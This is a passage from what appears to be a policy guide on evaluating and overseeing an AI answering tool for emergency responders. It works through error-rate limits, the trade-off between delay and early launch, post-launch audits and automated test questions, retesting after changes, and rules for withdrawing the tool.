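The vendor could truthfully advertise the chemical result as an error rate of 0.85 percent, which is below the county's limit, but its upper bound is nearly twice that limit. The county might still have approved the tool if crews had made far fewer errors with it than with the guidebook, but they made about as many.

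Suppose three of the four errors involved large ammonia spills, for which the tool used the wrong table. The county can't remove those spills from the results and pass the tool on the remaining questions, because that would be changing the test after seeing the score. It can either have the vendor fix the fault or take large ammonia spills off the approved list, and then run a new test with fresh questions.

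### How much evidence is enough

This testing takes months, and some argue that the delay also does harm. The Office of Management and Budget tells federal agencies to remove unnecessary requirements and adopt useful AI quickly. It also lets a chief AI officer waive a safeguard if following it would increase overall risk. Jensen and colleagues note that disasters often demand more than emergency managers can provide, and that AI products could help. In the Swiss drug trial, an app prevented most dosing errors. This is strong evidence that delay can do harm, since a long wait for perfect evidence could have harmed many children.

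Others argue that safeguards have to come first because early failures harm the public. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that careless choices about accuracy can have serious consequences for people in fields such as healthcare and policing. The Federation of American Scientists argues that guidance on risk assessments, public inventories and ways to seek redress is especially important for building trust in government AI. The budget office partly agrees, since its memorandum also warns against innovating in ways that harm the public or weaken its trust. Failures can also become very public, as when reporters exposed the faults in Cal Fire's chatbot. But none of these sources measures how much trust a failure destroys or how long that trust takes to recover.

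The argument against delay holds only if the tool would improve on current practice. The cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen produced no clear improvement, so a later launch might not have led to any more deaths. For chemical leaks, hardly anyone has measured how often crews make mistakes now, so neither side can calculate how much harm a delay would cause.

Where an agency does have the numbers, it can compare the two risks. Suppose responders ask four critical questions a day and make critical errors on 10 percent of them. The agency could test for another 75 days, during which 300 such questions will come up. If a good tool would cut the error rate to 4 percent, waiting costs 18 critical errors. If a bad tool would raise the rate to 16 percent, launching it now adds 18 errors every 75 days until somebody notices. Waiting is better when the chance that the tool is bad is greater than

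W / (W + B)

where W is the number of errors that waiting would cost if the tool is good, and B is the number a bad tool would add before the agency withdrew it.

| Time to notice a bad tool | Errors it adds (B) | Wait if the chance that the tool is bad exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 88 | 17% |
| 75 days | 18 | 50% |
| 30 days | 7 | 71% |

The calculation assumes that the extra testing would expose a bad tool and that every error does equal harm. Any lasting loss of trust would add to B. Even so, the calculation shows that good monitoring reduces the evidence an agency needs before launch. This helps with questions that come up every day, but a hazardous-materials team that asks two questions a week could use a bad tool for years before the errors stood out, so it needs nearly all its evidence before launch.

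### Monitoring after launch

If responders reject 5 percent of answers in the first month and 1 percent six months later, the tool may have improved or they may have stopped checking. To find out which, the agency needs experts to score a random sample of all the answers responders saw.

Suppose experts audit 50 answers a week, which takes about four hours, and the agency acts when three or more contain a critical error. If the true rate of critical errors is 0.5 percent, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.2 percent a week, or 10 percent a year. If the rate jumps to 5 percent, the audit has a 46 percent chance of detecting the increase in the first week and a 91 percent chance within four weeks. At 40 answers a day, responders could see about 56 answers with critical errors in those four weeks, so the agency also needs a faster check.

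Automatic questions can provide one. Every morning, software sends the tool 20 questions chosen at random from the prepared test, using a frozen copy of the files so that the right answers stay the same. If an unannounced update makes 5 percent of answers wrong, the chance that at least one wrong answer appears is 64 percent on the first day and 95 percent within three days. The checklist in Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* also includes alerting people when performance drops. This check doesn't replace the audit, because a frozen copy can't reveal errors in new documents.

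Incident reports can reveal harm that neither check would find, such as when a family goes to a closed shelter because someone read a correct answer aloud without its time stamp. Responders should be able to report a near miss in a sentence or two, without fear of punishment. The agency then matches the report to the log, tells the vendor and warns other users of the same product. It should keep the logs for longer than the Act's six-month minimum, because a county that opens shelters only in hurricane season needs the previous season's logs to compare one season with the next.

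### Retesting after a change

A new version can invalidate the evidence file. The Office of Management and Budget requires reassessment after a significant modification, which includes a change in how an agency uses a tool as well as a change to the software. For an answering tool, these are the main cases:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New language model | The whole prepared test and a short silent run |
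| New prompt (the standing instructions that the software gives the model) | The whole prepared test, because one sentence can change how often the tool declines |
| New edition of a document | Every test question that depends on the document, with a new answer key |
| New dispatch software or radio transcription | A silent run, to check that questions arrive intact |
| New display or warnings | The simulation with responders |

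The agency can reuse most of its questions, but it should replace any that the vendor has seen while fixing an error. Approval should expire after a year even if nothing seems to have changed, so that somebody has to look at the file again.

### When to withdraw the tool

During the first live trial, a single dangerous answer was enough reason to stop. After approval, that rule would be too strict for the county's shelter answers. A tool that just meets the 1 percent limit could still make four or five critical errors in a storm with 450 questions, and switching it off would return staff to a method with more errors. The rules below are suggestions that no study cited here has tested.

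| Event | Action |
|---|---|
| A critical error with a cause that could recur, such as an outdated file | Switch off the affected questions at once, and use the log to warn everyone who received the same answer |
| A critical error with no identifiable cause | Have specialists review similar answers the same day, and switch off those questions if they find another error |
| Three or more critical errors in 50 audited answers | Switch off that group of questions until the tool passes a new test |
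| A wrong answer to a morning test question, or a change the vendor didn't announce | Suspend all critical questions until retesting is complete |
| The yearly simulation shows no benefit over current practice | Withdraw the tool, even if its own accuracy hasn't changed |

The shift supervisor should be able to switch off the tool for one group of questions without shutting it down completely. In a hurricane, a complete shutdown could overload the specialists. The supervisor should announce the withdrawal by radio and name the fallback.

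The agency needs the same evidence to restore the tool as it needed to approve it the first time, and an official who wasn't responsible for buying the tool should sign the decision. The contract should let the agency stop paying while the tool is off. Otherwise, paying for an unused tool gives managers a reason to restore it too early.
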